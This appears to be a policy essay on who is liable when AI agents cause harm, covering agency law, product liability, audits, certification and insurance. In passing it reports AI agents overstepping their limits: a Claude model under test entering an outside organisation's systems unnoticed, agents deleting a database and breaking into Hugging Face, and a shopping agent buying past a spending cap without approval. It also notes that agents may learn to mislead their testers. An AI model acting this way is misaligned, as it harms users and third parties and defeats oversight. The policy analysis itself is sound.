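Unlike an employee, a computer program is a tool rather than an agent under American agency law, the law on acting for someone else. If a careless clerk deletes a client's files, the employer is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised the clerk properly. If software deletes the files, the client generally has to show that the company itself was careless or broke a contract. A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with an AI agent, which is hard to justify. A legislature could correct this by making companies liable for their AI agents' acts on the same terms as for employees' acts. This would add one rule to existing liability law and wouldn't require a new regulator or new audits.

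### Nobody may have intended the harm

Crimes such as hacking and fraud usually require intent, and an agent's operator may honestly have wanted something harmless.

Courts have sometimes decided disputes over software by looking at what its programmer knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. To decide whether one side had known about the mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program could only follow his rules. The court held that the exchange should not have reversed the trades. This method doesn't transfer well to an AI agent, because its developer didn't write a rule for each thing it does.

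Most liability law doesn't depend on intent. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes judging AI by objective standards, such as whether the people responsible took reasonable care. Product liability is stricter, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software.

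These rules still leave gaps. The European directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so a business like PocketOS could not use it to claim for a deleted customer database. Victims can't recover damages for negligence if reasonable care would not have prevented the harm, as Hawthorne pointed out. Criminal law also has a gap where intent is missing, which the Australian offence is meant to fill, but bribery law shows that legislators can deal with this one offence at a time.

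### The same agent works in many sectors

The same underlying model may book hospital appointments, pay invoices and write code for a power company. A health regulator sees the first use, and a bank supervisor may see the second. If the model has a fault that affects all these uses, each regulator may treat its own case as an isolated mistake.

Electricity and spreadsheets are also used in every sector, and no dedicated agency regulates how hospitals and banks use spreadsheets. A health regulator already knows which appointments are dangerous to cancel, which an AI regulator would have to learn. Data protection and cybersecurity rules already apply across many sectors.

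Cybersecurity rules place most of their duties on the organisation that suffers the intrusion, so Hugging Face had more obligations under them than an AI developer whose agent broke in. The Australian review also found that technical agencies and the officials who coordinate the response needed to share information better, even in a case that involved one country and one developer. This is a good reason to send reports about agents to a single place that can compare them, but a weaker reason to have one agency set the rules for agents in hospitals and banks.

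### Ordinary audits do not test behaviour

An ordinary security audit examines what a company does. In a SOC 2 examination, for instance, an accounting firm reports on whether a service company's controls protect its customers' data. The auditor might check that employees lose access to the company's systems on their last day. A company can pass the examination without anyone finding out what its AI agent does when an order form fails to load.

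For example, Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, Desai's firm, had certified it under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers matters such as whether a company assesses risks and assigns responsibilities. A year later, a Claude model under test entered an outside organisation's systems, and nobody noticed for seven months. This didn't contradict the certificate, which never covered how the model would behave.

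Defenders of existing audits can reply that auditors have adapted to new technology before, including computers. Security firms already test how a client's systems behave by attacking them with permission, so an auditor could hire specialists to test agents the same way.

Even so, this claim holds up against its objection better than the other three do. Testing an agent requires methods that most auditors don't have, because its behaviour can vary from day to day and it may have learned to mislead its testers. This is a reason for a separate audit category but has no bearing on who should pay when an agent does harm, so a government could accept separate audits and leave liability to the general law.

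### An agent buys the wrong fridge

Suppose Priya, who lives in the United States, pays $20 a month for a shopping agent. She gives it her credit card details, asks it to find a fridge for less than $900, and tells it to check with her before paying. Overnight it orders one for $2,400. The shop doesn't accept returns, so she sells the fridge for $1,700 and loses $700.

Her first problem under existing law is that the sale probably stands. Nearly every state has adopted a model statute under which a program can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did, and the shop received a valid order from her account with no way of knowing about the $900 limit. The statute lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's program, but this mistake came from her own program.

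Priya could dispute the charge with her bank. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. She gave the agent her card and received a fridge, so the bank will probably reject the dispute.

That leaves the company that provides the agent. Its terms limit its liability to a year's fees, or $240, which would leave her $460 short. Product liability and negligence law rarely compensate a customer for a purely financial loss like this one. She might have a stronger case if the company had advertised that its agent always asks before it pays, because that claim would be misleading, but few people would go to court over $460.

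A separate law for agents could require the provider to enforce a customer's spending limits with software that the agent can't change, and to keep a log of every approval. An examiner would make trial purchases each year to check that the limits hold. If a purchase exceeded the limit and the log showed no approval, the provider would refund the customer's loss. Priya would send in her complaint, the provider would find no approval, and she would get her $700. If she had approved the order at midnight and forgotten, the log would show the approval and she would get nothing. If the provider had lost the log, it would have to pay.

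The provider would pass the cost on to its customers. If one purchase in 10,000 went wrong like this, with an average loss of $700, the refunds would add 7 cents to each purchase. The logs and the examiner might well cost more than the refunds.

But Congress could also give Priya her refund by changing the card rules to treat purchases outside an agent's recorded limits as unauthorised. In the European Union she would need no new law, because consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Whichever rule applies, someone must be able to prove what limit she set and whether she approved the order. That requires a log, which is the part of the imaginary regime that existing law doesn't provide.

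If a stranger's AI agent cancels a hospital's bookings, the hospital has no contract with the agent's developer and no card payment to dispute. It never chose to take the risk, and it may not know whose agent was responsible. The case for separate liability rules is strongest for outsiders like this.

### Standards, certificates and insurance

Companies that want to show customers that their agents are safe can already buy a certificate. The start-up AIUC combines a standard for agents, AIUC-1, with testing and insurance. Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, recently joined AIUC to offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification. Testers examine the agents themselves every quarter, which is sensible because an agent's behaviour changes whenever the developer updates the model.

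Use appears to be at an early stage. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced early in 2026 that it had obtained insurance based on AIUC-1 testing. ISO 42001 has many more certificate holders, including large cloud companies, but it certifies how they manage AI. Neither kind of certificate has existed long enough for anyone to tell whether certified agents cause less harm, and the first companies to volunteer are probably more careful than average anyway.

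Insurance could do more than a certificate, as with factory boilers, because an insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous agent. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for AI systems that perform worse than they did when it first assessed them. For example, the policy might pay if a chatbot's answers fell from 95 per cent correct to 85 per cent. An agent that was bad from the start would presumably be expensive or impossible to insure, which would be useful for its owner to know.

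Other insurers have moved to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude claims involving generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions.

Insurers have good reason to be nervous about covering AI agents. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each customer has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim in a year. If the claims are independent, as they were when factory boilers exploded one at a time, the insurer can expect about 10 a year, costing $10 million. But if all 1,000 customers run agents built on the same model and an update introduces a serious fault, it could face $1 billion of claims in a week.

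An insurer also prices only the harm its customer would have to pay for. If the law doesn't make a developer liable to the hospital whose appointments its agent cancelled, the developer's insurer has no reason to test for wrongful cancellations. Private insurance therefore can't replace liability rules, because insurers need those rules to know what to inspect.
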